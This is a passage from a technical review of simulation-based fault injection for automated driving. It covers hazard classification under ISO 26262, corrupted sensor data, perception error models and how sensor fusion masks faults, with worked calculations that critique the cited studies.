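
| Scenario | Speed difference | Time until the crash | Classes | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 50 km/h, stationary car 120 m ahead | 42 km/h | 8.9 s | S3, C1, E4 | B |
| Both at 50 km/h, 40 m apart, front car brakes at 6 m/s² | 44 km/h | 4.3 s | S3, C1, E4 | B |
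| Both at 50 km/h, 12 m apart, front car brakes at 2 m/s² | 22 km/h | 3.8 s | S1, C2, E4 | A |
| Both at 50 km/h, 12 m apart, front car brakes at 6 m/s² | 41 km/h | 1.0 s | S3, C3, E4 | D |

The 1.0 seconds in the last line must be wrong, because a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about two seconds to close a 12-metre gap. Two seconds is still C3, so the level stays the same.

Seven of the 12 scenarios were rated B, one A, three QM and one D. Under ISO 26262, a safety goal takes the highest level among its hazards, so the goal that the system brakes for obstacles would be rated D. Sini assigned B instead, because he treated the D scenario as misuse by a driver who deliberately keeps too short a distance and relies on the system. But 12 metres at 50 km/h is a gap of about 0.9 seconds, which is short but not unusual in town traffic, and the scenario comes from a standard test procedure. The engineer's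 view of the driver, rather than the highest simulated result, therefore determined the final level.

Sini and Violante (2020) argue in *A simulation-based methodology for aiding advanced driver assistance systems hazard analysis* that simulation makes the classification more objective. This is true of the speeds and times, which anyone with the same model can reproduce. But engineers still choose the limits between classes and the exposure, and they still assume that the driver never brakes. The limits are also close together. In the frozen-camera example, the collision at 11 km/h would be S0 and the one at 35 km/h S2, but an impact at 36 km/h would be S3.

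Sini notes that the controllability class loses most of its purpose for a car that drives without human supervision, because nobody is there to brake. If engineers then assume C3, all seven scenarios at level B move to level D, even though the simulated crashes are the same.

A second Turin study tried to simulate the driver's response. Sini, D'Auria and Violante (2020), in *Towards Vehicle-Level Simulator Aided Failure Mode, Effect, and Diagnostic Analysis*, modelled an electric car with a separate motor for each rear wheel and no mechanical differential (the gear that lets the wheels turn at different speeds in a bend). They injected a fault that kept one electronic switch in the left motor's power supply open, so the left wheel received less torque than the right and the car tended to turn. A feedback controller with a delay for human reaction time represented an average driver and steered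 the car along a set path. They aimed to classify each failure mode as safe or dangerous and as detected or undetected by the car's own software, with dangerous and undetected being the worst combination.

When one motor is faulty, the software limits the healthy motor to the same speed. When the car accelerated from 0 to 130 km/h, this narrowed its heading error from between −0.5 and 0.6 degrees to between −0.2 and 0.2 degrees, and also reduced the sideways drift. On a track with three bends at 100 km/h, it reduced the drift but increased the heading error. When the car braked through the bends, the heading error again increased and the drift did not improve. Judged by heading alone, the software makes the car worse in bends. Sini and colleagues considered both measures, found all the errors acceptable and kept the software.

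A simulation with a single average driver can show whether a typical person would stay on the road, but it cannot give a controllability class, because the classes depend on the share of drivers who avoid harm. To tell C1 from C2, an engineer would have to repeat the run with many drivers of different skill and reaction time, and have data on how skill and reaction time vary across the population.

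### Rules that write an FMEA rating directly

In *Automatic Failure Modes and Effects Analysis of an Electronic Fuel Injection Model*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) assigned the FMEA severity rating directly from the simulated signals, without using the ISO classes. Their tool injects faults into a model built in Simulink, a widely used engineering simulation program, compares each run with a fault-free "golden run", and fills in the effect and severity columns. They describe the classification module as "AI-based", but it is a set of hand-written rules and the paper reports no training.

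In their case study the faults were in four engine sensors. The severity was 8 if the engine speed fell to zero. If the speed departed from its normal 1,400 revolutions per minute by more than 20, 15, 10 or 5%, the severity was 7, 6, 5 or 4. Higher fuel consumption alone gave a rating between 1 and 4. The tool ran 328 injections, with these results:

| Effect | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| None (masked) | 149 |
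| Higher fuel consumption | 10 |
| Engine hesitates | 35 |
| Engine stops | 134 |

One failure mode could produce several of these effects. When the crankshaft sensor reported 140% of the true value, the severity was 1, and at 150% it was 4. Readings that were too low were worse. The severity was 7 at 80% of the true value and 8 at 70%, where the engine stopped.

The rules base severity on the largest deviation in a run, however short it is. With the crankshaft signal at 80%, the engine speed was wrong by only 0.3% on average but by 54.8% at its worst moment, so the severity was 7. At 150%, the average error was larger, 0.8%, but the peak was 8.9%, so the severity was only 4. Using the peak is defensible if a brief stumble is dangerous, for example when the driver is pulling out into traffic. However, the rules don't take traffic into account, so a stopped engine is rated 8 whether the car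 is on a motorway or in a car park.

Lee and colleagues left the occurrence and detection ratings to experts. They hope to calculate occurrence later with fault tree analysis, which derives the probability of a failure from the probabilities of its causes.

### Why a run cannot say how often harm occurs

In the fuel injection study, 134 of 328 injections stopped the engine, or 41%. It would be a mistake to read this as a 41% chance that a sensor fault stops a real engine, because Lee and colleagues chose how large the injected errors would be. If they had added more small errors, the percentage would probably have fallen. A simulated run gives a conditional result, the harm that follows if this fault occurs in this scenario. To get the unconditional risk, an engineer has to know how often the fault and the scenario occur:

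rate of harm = sum over all scenarios of (fault rate × share of time in the scenario × chance of harm given both)

Only the last factor comes from fault injection. *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* (Gyllenhammar, 2025) likewise notes that a quantitative assessment needs both the probability of each outcome and the injuries it causes. It adds that rare cases with severe consequences are especially hard to find by testing scenarios.

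*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) shows what data the other factors need. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision. The model multiplies the rate of perception errors, whether from faulty hardware or a poorly trained network, by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. It does this separately for errors that make the road look safer than it is, such as a missed car, and for false alarms, then adds the two products.

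They applied it to motorway driving in Germany and considered only missed cars. A false alarm would have to last about a second, with another car less than 20 metres behind at 130 km/h, to cause a severe collision. They used drone recordings of real traffic to estimate how often a miss would be dangerous, counting a situation as dangerous if the car ahead was braking or the time to collision was under five seconds. Simulation could replace this yes-or-no rule with a collision probability for each kind of perception error.

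| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives 0.199, so about one miss in five would lead to a collision. Human drivers on German motorways have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours. To match that rate, a car can have a safety-relevant miss no more than about once in 26,000 hours (130,000 × 0.199).

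Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation forwards, from a measured error rate to collisions. They tested a research detector that uses only lidar and misses about one object in ten on 1.4 hours of public recordings. The detector made three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. Counting every frame as a separate error gives 12.1 errors per hour (the paper prints "per second") and a severe collision about every 25 minutes.

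This is not an estimate for a real automated car, which would have more sensors, and the recordings did not come from motorways. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much the result depends on the data. If each miss counts once, however long it lasts, the same recordings give a collision every 2.3 hours. Because there were only three misses, the true rate could easily be five times lower or three times higher. The team says the next thing to add to the model is the duration of errors.

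The multiplication also assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. When heavy rain both hides the car ahead from the sensors and makes traffic brake more often, the product is too low. An engineer could avoid this by measuring the error rate separately for each type of situation, but this needs far more data because the few recorded errors would be divided among the situations.

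### An example where the worst outcome ranks second

All numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an automated car has two failure modes, and each is dangerous in only one type of scenario.

| | Steering sticks at full lock | Camera freezes briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Fault rate | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| Share of driving time in the dangerous scenario | 20% | 5% |
| Injected runs that end in a collision | 90% | 2% |
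| Typical collision speed and severity class | 60 km/h, S3 | 24 km/h, S1 |
| Collisions per hour of driving | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FMEA ratings (severity × occurrence × detection) | 10 × 2 × 4 = 80 | 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 |

In the injected runs, the steering fault is far worse because it almost always causes a severe crash. But the camera fault is so much more common that it causes about 56 times as many collisions. If a million of these cars each drove 400 hours a year, the camera fault would cause 40 minor collisions a year and the steering fault fewer than one severe collision. The camera fault also has the higher risk priority number.

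If the team considers one severe collision worse than 56 minor ones, fixing the steering fault still has priority over fixing the camera. Neither the simulation nor the failure rates can determine which is worse.

ISO 26262 would also rank the steering fault first. With C3 for both faults, the steering fault gets level D (S3, E4) and the camera fault gets level A (S1, E3). The fault rate doesn't affect the level, because the level determines how rare the manufacturer must make the fault. Some researchers have suggested deriving the levels from safety requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, but this would not provide the fault rate either.

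The integrity level also depends on how finely the engineer divides the scenarios. If the engineer splits the camera's dangerous scenario into ten narrower ones, by weather and type of road, each covering 0.5% of driving time, exposure drops from E3 to E2 in each of them and the level drops from A to QM. The car is no safer, because the ten smaller products still add up to the same collision rate of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Sini warns against this "exposure trick" and advises engineers to list only scenarios in which the hazard makes a real difference.

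## Corrupted sensor data

The easiest place to inject a fault into a car driven by a learned network is between the sensors and the driving software. The tester intercepts the simulated sensor data, changes them and passes them on, without needing to know how the network works. The outcome is a valid FMEA entry only if the changed data resemble what a failing sensor produces.

### Wrong content, wrong time or wrong place

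Dirt on a camera's lens corrupts the image. An uncorrupted image can still be a faulty input if it arrives late or if the camera no longer points where the software assumes, for example after being knocked.

To make the content wrong, the tester changes the pixels. Ceccarelli and Secci wrote a library that does this in 130 settings, most of them of these types:

| Failure | How the library imitates it | Settings |
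|---|---|---|
| Scratches, dirt, rain, ice or condensation on the lens | Lays a picture of the scratches, dirt and so on over the image | 64 |
| Lens out of focus | Replaces each pixel with the average of a square around it | 25 |
| Wrong brightness | Scales the brightness by a factor from 0 (black) to 15 (almost white) | 10 |
| No noise reduction | Adds random numbers to the image | 10 |
| Dead pixels | Turns single pixels or whole lines black | 6 |
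| Colour filter not working | Converts the image to shades of grey | 1 |

(The mildest blur setting averages over a single pixel, so it leaves the image unchanged.)

A tester can corrupt lidar data by randomly shifting the coordinates of the points in the cloud, or stop the data altogether. For satellite positioning, the tester shifts the latitude and longitude. The tester can also add a constant offset or noise to an inertial measurement unit's readings of acceleration and rate of turn.

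For a timing fault, the tester delays, repeats or drops sensor messages without changing their content. For a calibration fault, the tester changes the values the software uses for where the sensor is mounted on the car and which way it faces.

Simple geometry gives the size of the resulting error. If the vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h, an image that arrives 100 ms late shows a parked car 1.4 metres further away than it now is. A camera that has turned by one degree places a car 50 metres ahead about 0.9 metres to one side, but a car 10 metres ahead only 0.17 metres. An object detector would score as well as usual on these images, because they are intact and the parked car is plainly visible. Timing and calibration faults therefore only show up when a later component converts the images into positions on the road.

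### The first tools

Jha and colleagues presented AVFI in 2018, when most researchers were testing the components of automated cars separately. The tool could corrupt the sensors, the driving network and the hardware during a complete simulated drive, and could delay, drop or reorder data passing between components. They tested it in the CARLA simulator on a network that had one front camera and was trained to imitate recorded driving. Sensor faults lowered the share of completed trips and made that share vary more between scenarios.

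Jha and colleagues also delayed the network's commands to the steering and pedals. With a delay of 30 frames, or two seconds, the car committed significantly more traffic violations per kilometre. A car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in that time, so the rise is hardly surprising, though they call the delay "a mere 2 s". The results were preliminary, and AVFI's main legacy is the idea of measuring faults by how they affect the whole car's behaviour.

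Ceccarelli and Secci started with their FMEA of the camera, which has no risk ratings, and ran experiments in place of the ratings. Their 130 settings leave out several rows of the FMEA. Water in the camera body and a dead signal processor produce no image to alter, and heat and sand can alter the image in too many ways. Ceccarelli and Secci judged wind damage too rare to include.

How much a fault harmed the six object detectors had little to do with how bad the image looked to a person. The four single-camera detectors scored below 10% on greyscale images, compared with 86 to 89% on clean ones. None of the detectors had trained on images with altered colours. When the signal processor failed to remove the coloured fringes that a lens leaves around edges, FastBox's score fell from 87% to 23% at the milder of two levels. Adding 500 dead pixels lowered no detector's score by more than about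 four points.

In tests of stereo detectors, which judge depth from a pair of cameras, Ceccarelli and Secci corrupted only one camera. The second camera seems to have helped against some failures. Lens flare lowered the stereo detectors' scores by at most 13 points, compared with roughly 27 to 32 for single-camera detectors, and on greyscale images the stereo detector DSGN lost only about 3% at finding cars in the picture. Other failures did great harm even in one camera. Mild colour fringes in one picture reduced DSGN's score for locating cars in three dimensions from 71% to about 1%, probably because it has to match the two pictures.

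The closed-loop runs covered about 80 hours of simulated driving in three kinds of weather. The five worst settings were a black image, strong blur, strong noise, condensation and the broken lens. Banding (faint stripes across the picture) led to only two more collisions than the golden runs.

Most collisions happened in turns. The agent could usually still avoid a vehicle straight ahead, since even a badly damaged image showed that something was there, but it could no longer plan a path round a corner. Its training had included blurred and noisy images, but this evidently did not protect it at the strengths tested. The effect of a severity level in such a library depends heavily on image size. Here the blur averaged over 12 pixels in an image only 384 pixels wide, so it removed much more detail than the same setting would from the larger images in the detector tests.

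### What followed

Later tools built on both studies. According to Possenti and colleagues, the testing framework FADE reuses the camera failures from the FMEA, adds lidar failures, and automatically generates many varied tests. CarFASE injects brightness changes and scattered black and white pixels into OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. DriveFI searches for the faults that do the most damage.

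Possenti and colleagues released 94 fault-injection routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each with four severity levels. The routines can corrupt a continuous stretch of frames and label each frame with the fault and its severity, which helps to train and test fault detectors. So far they have shown the effects only on recorded sensor data, not on how a car drives when it uses the corrupted data.

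Recorded data can make a serious fault look mild. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) tests an end-to-end driving network on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Replacing all camera images with blank ones raised the share of planned paths that led to a collision from 0.09% to 1.83%. This is a twentyfold increase, but about 98% of the paths planned from blank images were still collision-free. The test is open-loop, meaning the car never follows the planned paths, so errors cannot build up.

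### Lidar, positioning and inertial faults

The most systematic results for a modular driving stack come from *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (Matos et al., 2025). Matos and colleagues connected CARLA to Autoware, an open-source driving stack that has run shuttles and delivery robots, and corrupted the sensor messages sent from CARLA to Autoware. A simulated van drove a town route with a stop sign, a right turn, a pedestrian crossing and an intersection. They injected no camera faults because the camera did not work in their version of Autoware.

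Each run had one fault, which began at one of five points on the route and lasted until the end. Either the sensor went silent or it sent severely noisy data. "Severe" meant an error of 2 to 10% of the distance for each lidar point, and of 5 to 50% for the inertial readings. In 25 golden runs with ordinary sensor noise, the van always arrived without incident. The 50 faulty runs ended as follows:

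| Sensor | Silent | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 5 collisions | 5 timeouts |
| Gyroscope (rate of turn) | 5 arrivals | 3 collisions, 1 lane or route departure, 1 timeout |
| Accelerometer | 5 arrivals | 5 arrivals |
| Orientation reading | 5 arrivals | 5 arrivals |
| Satellite positioning | 5 arrivals | 5 arrivals |

Noisy data from the gyroscope was worse than no data, which an FMEA team might not expect, though for the lidar losing the data was worse. Autoware estimates the van's position by matching lidar scans to a stored map, and it uses the gyroscope to keep track of the heading between matches. It did without the gyroscope when the sensor sent no data, but noise put wrong turn rates into the estimate and the van swerved.

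When the lidar stopped sending messages, the van lost its position and its view of obstacles but kept driving until it hit something. Heavy noise made it stop, which Matos and colleagues count as failing safely, though that is more convincing on a quiet street than on a motorway. A simple monitor that stopped the van whenever lidar messages ceased might have prevented all five collisions, so the severity in this row is partly due to the lack of such a monitor.

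Matos and colleagues repeated the gyroscope noise test five more times from each starting point because the van behaved differently from run to run. The 25 extra runs ended in 14 collisions, five departures and six timeouts. At the right turn, the van had stopped and the original run had timed out, but the five repeats ended in three collisions and two departures. Every other case in the table was run only once per starting point.

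Matos and colleagues say that their severe positioning noise of 0.0002 degrees corresponds to about 10 metres. But a degree of latitude is roughly 111 kilometres, so the typical north-south error was about 22 metres, and the van tolerated a larger error than they report.

### One failure mode, several severities

In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi report how a driving system copes when its cameras lose frames. Their hardware-in-the-loop bench runs CARLA on a workstation and the driving software on the kind of small computer a car might carry. This setup is meant to capture timing effects that a pure simulation misses. The cameras send ten frames a second. The bench delays the time stamps of some frames, and the perception network discards any frame that arrives too late.

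These are the shares of successful missions for the modular driving stack, both on the bench and in the tests that their language model generated:

| Manoeuvre | Tests | 1% of frames lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | Bench | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| | Generated | 97.9% | 96.1% | 95.9% | 92.4% |
| Sharp bend | Bench | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| | Generated | 99.6% | 98.6% | 94.8% | 86.2% |
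| Overtaking | Bench | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |
| | Generated | 94.8% | 85.3% | 71.7% | 62.3% |

With 10% of frames lost on the bench, the car failed in about 6% of missions when following another vehicle and in 45% when overtaking, with the same camera, fault and software. The severity of "camera loses frames" therefore depends on the manoeuvre, and an FMEA needs a separate row for each manoeuvre, or at least a note of which one the rating refers to. At 1% loss, the differences between manoeuvres almost disappear, so the rows also need to state the loss rate.

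Mission failure does not indicate severity, because an abandoned overtake and a head-on collision would both count as failures. The loss rate also does not show how the lost frames are distributed. A ten-second overtake involves 100 frames, of which the car loses about ten. If the lost frames are scattered singly, the car never goes more than 0.2 seconds without a new picture, but if they are consecutive, it drives on an old picture for about a second and covers some 15 metres at 50 km/h.

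Yuan and Kurdahi also tested PilotNet, a small end-to-end network that only keeps the car in its lane. At 10% loss it succeeded in 90.3% of lane-following missions and 84.6% of sharp bends. The bench can also misalign cameras and flip bits in the computer. The published results cover the bit flips, which did the most harm in the modular stack's control module and the least in perception.

### Tests written by a language model

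The generated tests in the table come from a model with 14 billion parameters. To train it, Yuan and Kurdahi used 600 combinations of a driving scenario and a fault. For each one, the model wrote a program in Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes, and the bench ran it. A second model scored features of the resulting video, such as the road, the obstacles and any vehicles cutting in, and software compared the scores with those of a run that engineers had prepared by hand. If the scores differed too much, the first model received a description of the mismatch and tried again. Yuan and Kurdahi then fine-tuned it on the corrected programs, so it now writes a test in one attempt.

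The test used 200 combinations that the model had not seen. Before training, 68% of the model's programs for the modular stack compiled and 81% of those ran, so just over half were usable. After training, nearly nine in ten were usable. Agreement with the hand-prepared runs rose from 0.45 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the generated tests, as on the bench, overtaking is far more sensitive than the other manoeuvres. Most of the figures are within four points of the bench. The exception is overtaking with 10% of frames lost, where the success rate is 62.3% in the generated tests and 54.6% on the bench. Part of this gap may be chance, since the bench percentages for the modular stack all fit 240 runs per figure, and with that many runs the 54.6% could easily be off by six points. But the largest error is in the most dangerous case, and it makes the fault look milder than it does on the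 bench. Yuan and Kurdahi claim only that the order of the results carries over, so an engineer could use generated tests to find the manoeuvres that need attention but should take the ratings from the bench.

The estimated saving from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault, a factor of 72, covers only preparation. Each run still takes 12 minutes on the bench. For 20 types of fault and 1,000 runs, they calculate:

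by hand: 20 × 12 h + 1,000 × 0.2 h = 440 h

with the model: 20 × 10 min + 1,000 × 0.2 h ≈ 203 h

The whole campaign is therefore 2.16 times faster. With 1,000 runs for every type of fault, the total would fall from 4,240 hours to about 4,003, a saving of under 6%. The estimate also leaves out the work of preparing the training runs.

### How sensor fusion masks a fault

The van with the faulty satellite receiver arrived every time because Autoware combines several sensors, which engineers call sensor fusion. It uses a Kalman filter, which gives each measurement a weight according to its expected error. In the simplest case, with one position *x*₁ from the lidar and one position *x*₂ from the satellite receiver, and typical errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, the combined position is

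*x* = (*x*₁/*s*₁² + *x*₂/*s*₂²) / (1/*s*₁² + 1/*s*₂²)

Suppose the lidar is usually accurate to 0.1 metres and the receiver to 2 metres. The receiver then has a weight of 0.25%, so a 22-metre error in its reading shifts the combined position by about 5 centimetres. In open country the lidar finds few landmarks to match. If its typical error there is 5 metres, the receiver has a weight of 86%, and the same error shifts the position by 19 metres.

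Matos and colleagues warn that their result holds for a town route and that satellite positioning may matter more on open highways. An FMEA entry of "no effect" would therefore be wrong for a car that later leaves town. A masked fault is also hard to find because, as Possenti and colleagues point out, fusion can hide the degradation without revealing which sensor is faulty. The FMEA row may then deserve a low severity rating but a high detection rating (meaning the fault is hard to detect), because the car could drive for months with a broken receiver until the lidar fails as well.

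Some newer driving networks learn how much to trust each sensor. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) tests such a network in CARLA by replaying each route with the camera corrupted, with the lidar corrupted and with both corrupted. It compares the results with those of a similar network that lacks the learned weighting. When both sensors are corrupted, neither can fully make up for the other.

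Sensor fusion can also fail when data arrive too late. Lambertini, Pini and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting*, tested the software of an autonomous racing car overtaking at an initial 270 km/h. They removed all satellite and optical measurements and delayed the inertial data and the lidar-based position estimate by 100 ms. The car wobbled, completed the overtake and stopped safely. When they increased the delay of the position estimate to 500 ms, the car hit its opponent and left the track. At 270 km/h, the estimate lagged about 38 metres behind the car with the longer delay, compared with 7.5 metres with the shorter one.

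### Which corruptions resemble real failures

Sensor silence, delay and dropped frames are the easiest failures to simulate accurately because the tester does not have to invent false data. The main uncertainty is how long real interruptions last and how they are spaced.

Random noise is a poorer imitation of real sensor faults. Matos and colleagues used noise that averages to zero, and they acknowledge that real inertial sensors drift, that satellite positioning errors between tall buildings are occasionally very large, and that rain makes a lidar lose points. A constant offset can cause a much larger error than zero-average noise. If a gyroscope reads 0.5 degrees per second too high for ten seconds and nothing corrects it, the estimated heading is 5 degrees off. If it takes 100 readings per second and each has a random error of about 0.5 degrees per second, the errors mostly cancel and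 the heading is off by about 0.16 degrees. The arrivals with a noisy accelerometer are therefore weak evidence about one with a constant offset.

Overlaid pictures of dirt or scratches probably look right in a single image, but they stay the same when the light changes. Ceccarelli and Secci left lens flare out of their driving runs because it depends on where the sun is as the car moves. Testers can rarely check such imitations against real failures, because public driving data with degraded sensors mostly show bad weather. Possenti and colleagues found that hardware, calibration and firmware faults are under-represented in these data.

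Lambertini and colleagues reproduced a real failure in simulation. At a race in Abu Dhabi on 27 April 2024, their car lost its inertial data for 400 ms as it entered a corner, and the lidar-based position estimate drifted off the track. The software rejected the estimate and stopped the car safely. In the simulation, the team let the car drive on without that estimate. Its calculated position strayed only slightly from the true one until the uncertainty passed the safety limit, and then the car stopped. The car could have stayed in the race if the lidar-based estimate had recovered before that point.

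## Wrong perception outputs fed to the planner

In a modular driving stack, a tester can take the true list of objects from the simulator and falsify it before it reaches the planner. Unlike corrupting sensor data, this does not require producing plausible images or lidar scans or running the perception network on them.

Feeding wrong perception outputs directly to the planner mainly makes simulation faster, because it skips rendering and processing images. According to *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022), those steps make a simulation take about ten times as much computation. Skipping them also avoids relying on a detector trained on photographs, which may make different mistakes on rendered images, so that a crash in the simulator may not correspond to one on the road.

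One falsified entry can also represent many causes. The planner receives the same list whether a pedestrian is missing because the network generalises poorly, the lens is dirty or two components are not synchronised. An engineer can therefore study the effect before anyone has found the cause. But the cause column of the FMEA row stays empty, and the method does not work for end-to-end networks.

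### Ways for the list to be wrong

An object can be missing from the list, present without existing, in the wrong class, or in the wrong place. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, call such errors hallucinations and inject six types:

| Error | What the injector does to the list | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Removes one chosen vehicle | Poor generalisation by the network |
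| Phantom | Adds a vehicle that does not exist | Spurious detection |
| Linear drift | Multiplies every vehicle's distance from the junction by the same random factor between 0 and 2 | Calibration drift |
| Angular drift | Rotates the detected positions by 5 to 25 degrees | A camera knocked out of line |
| Blind region | Removes every vehicle in a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide | Badly placed sensor |
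| Delay | Freezes the list for 0.29 or 0.58 seconds, then replays the stored lists late | Overloaded processor |

An injected error also needs a persistence, the rule for how long it lasts. In this scheme, a permanent error lasts the whole run. For an intermittent error, the software draws a random number in every control cycle, about every 14.5 milliseconds, and applies the error for that cycle only.

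Robots make the same kinds of mistake. *StopWatch* (2026) examines a robot that has to find a named object indoors and stop beside it. Three perception errors account for 69% of the failures: the robot reports an object that is not in view, underestimates the distance to a visible one, or misses one in plain sight.

### Perception error models

Instead of inventing errors, a tester can copy those of a real system. A perception error model takes the true list of objects and returns a list with the sort of mistakes that a particular perception system makes. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed the formulation that most later work uses:

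PEM(*W*) ≈ *W* + *E*

The car's response is DP(*W* + *E*), where DP is the driving policy (the software that decides what the car does), *W* is the true set of objects, and *E* is the combined error of the sensors and the perception software. The plus sign is loose notation, since *E* can delete an object as well as shift it. Two studies from 2025, *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* and *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, use the same formula to analyze controllers mathematically, with *E* limited to a few classes such as missed detections, noise and bounded bias.

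The 2020 models were made by hand. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted theirs to the perception module of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They replayed the 1,000 recorded scenes of nuScenes through the module and matched each object it reported with a labelled object no more than 10 metres away. They then grouped the labelled objects by distance (10-metre rings), direction (30-degree sectors) and how much of the object was visible (four levels), and estimated seven numbers for each combination.

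Two of the numbers describe detection as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. One is the probability of detecting an object that the software detected a moment ago, and the other is the probability of detecting one it has just missed. The remaining five describe the errors in distance and direction as a bell curve. Some combinations contain few objects, so the fitting procedure moves their estimates towards those of neighbouring zones.

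Piazzoni and colleagues fitted one model to Apollo with a front camera only, one with lidar only and one with all sensors. They connected each to Apollo's driving policy in a simulator and ran three scenarios 500 times each. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or vehicle, a distance they treat as equivalent to a collision.

| Sensors behind the model | Pedestrian steps into the road | Slow car ahead | Both |
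|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two. The car failed because the reported positions were so inaccurate that Apollo did not predict the collision, which a detection score would not have shown. The combined scenario was safer than the pedestrian alone because Apollo drove more slowly with a car in front. These results do not show that cameras are unsafe in general, since the models describe a hypothetical vehicle that runs Apollo's software on the nuScenes sensors, and that pairing may have caused some of the errors.

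### When the model may stand in for the detector

Innes and Ramamoorthy state the condition precisely. Let *f*(*s*) be the real detector's probability of detecting an obstacle in state *s*, and let *g*(*s*) be the few "salient" facts about that state which the simulator can supply, such as the obstacle's type and distance. The surrogate *h* may replace the detector if

*f*(*s*) = *h*(*g*(*s*)) for every state *s*

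The surrogate must make the same errors as the detector in the same states. The salient facts must therefore include any circumstance that changes the detector's error rate, but the simulation doesn't need to be photorealistic.

Innes and Ramamoorthy trained a small neural network to predict whether YOLO, a widely used object detector, would detect an obstacle, given the vehicle's type, position, orientation and degree of occlusion. They used 37,498 obstacles from the KITTI road images. The network predicted YOLO's misses only roughly. Given one obstacle that YOLO had detected and one that it had missed, the network assigned the higher detection probability to the detected one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Innes and Ramamoorthy point out that weather, time of day and reflections also affect detectors and that KITTI has no labels for them.

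Their surrogate cannot produce phantom obstacles either, because it only decides whether the detector finds an obstacle that exists. The fitted Apollo models have the same limitation because they process the true objects one by one.

Piazzoni and colleagues consider a model of perception errors valid only if the car behaves comparably with the model and with the real perception system. Checking this for a model fitted to real recordings would require track tests. An easier check, which they call arguably less effective, is whether the simulated errors have the same size and distribution as the real ones.

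### Long gaps and short ones

As with lost camera frames, misses that cluster in time are far more dangerous than the same number of scattered ones. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 1% of frames, the camera delivers 20 frames a second, and the car crashes if the detector misses the obstacle for a full second. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in 20 given consecutive frames is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If the overall rate is still 1% but each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability rises to 0.01 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1 in 740.

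Innes and Ramamoorthy used adaptive sampling, which steers the simulation towards rare failures, to estimate a collision probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ per run in a braking test. Their surrogate for the YOLO detector draws each frame's result from the obstacle's current state alone and ignores whether the detector missed the obstacle in earlier frames. If YOLO's misses persist for reasons the obstacle's state doesn't capture, the true probability could be many orders of magnitude higher.

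In a 2020 closed-loop simulation study, Piazzoni and colleagues had Apollo follow another car to a red light while their model randomly removed that car from the object list. They varied the share of time the lead car was visible and the average length of the gaps. Increasing the visible share helped only up to about 75%, and the length of the longest gap mattered much more. Even when the lead car was visible for a small share of the time, Apollo could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

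Short interruptions were also dangerous when a pedestrian was crossing the road. In this test Apollo received the pedestrian's correct position in every frame, but the model sometimes made it lose track and treat the pedestrian as a new object. As the probability of losing track approached 50%, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict that their paths would cross and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this to the fatal crash of an experimental automated car in March 2018. "Object lost for one frame" therefore needs one rating for an object ahead in the lane and another for an object about to enter the lane.

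*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that when the lead vehicle on a motorway disappeared from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new detection and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the car came within a metre of the vehicle ahead in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without the error.

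The fitted Apollo models can't reliably learn a gap of 0.4 seconds, because the nuScenes labels are half a second apart and the gap can fall between two of them.

### How errors pass from one perception stage to the next

Clusters of misses often begin further upstream. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, injected faults into the camera images in a simulator and recorded when the object detector then missed something. They modelled the rate of misses at time *t* as

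rate(*t*) = *b* + sum over earlier bad images *i* of *M* *w* e^(−*w*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *b* is the detector's ordinary rate of misses and *tᵢ* is the time of a bad image. Each bad image raises the rate, and the effect fades at a speed set by *w*. *M* is the average number of extra misses one bad image causes. This is a Hawkes process, a type of model in which one event makes others more likely for a while.

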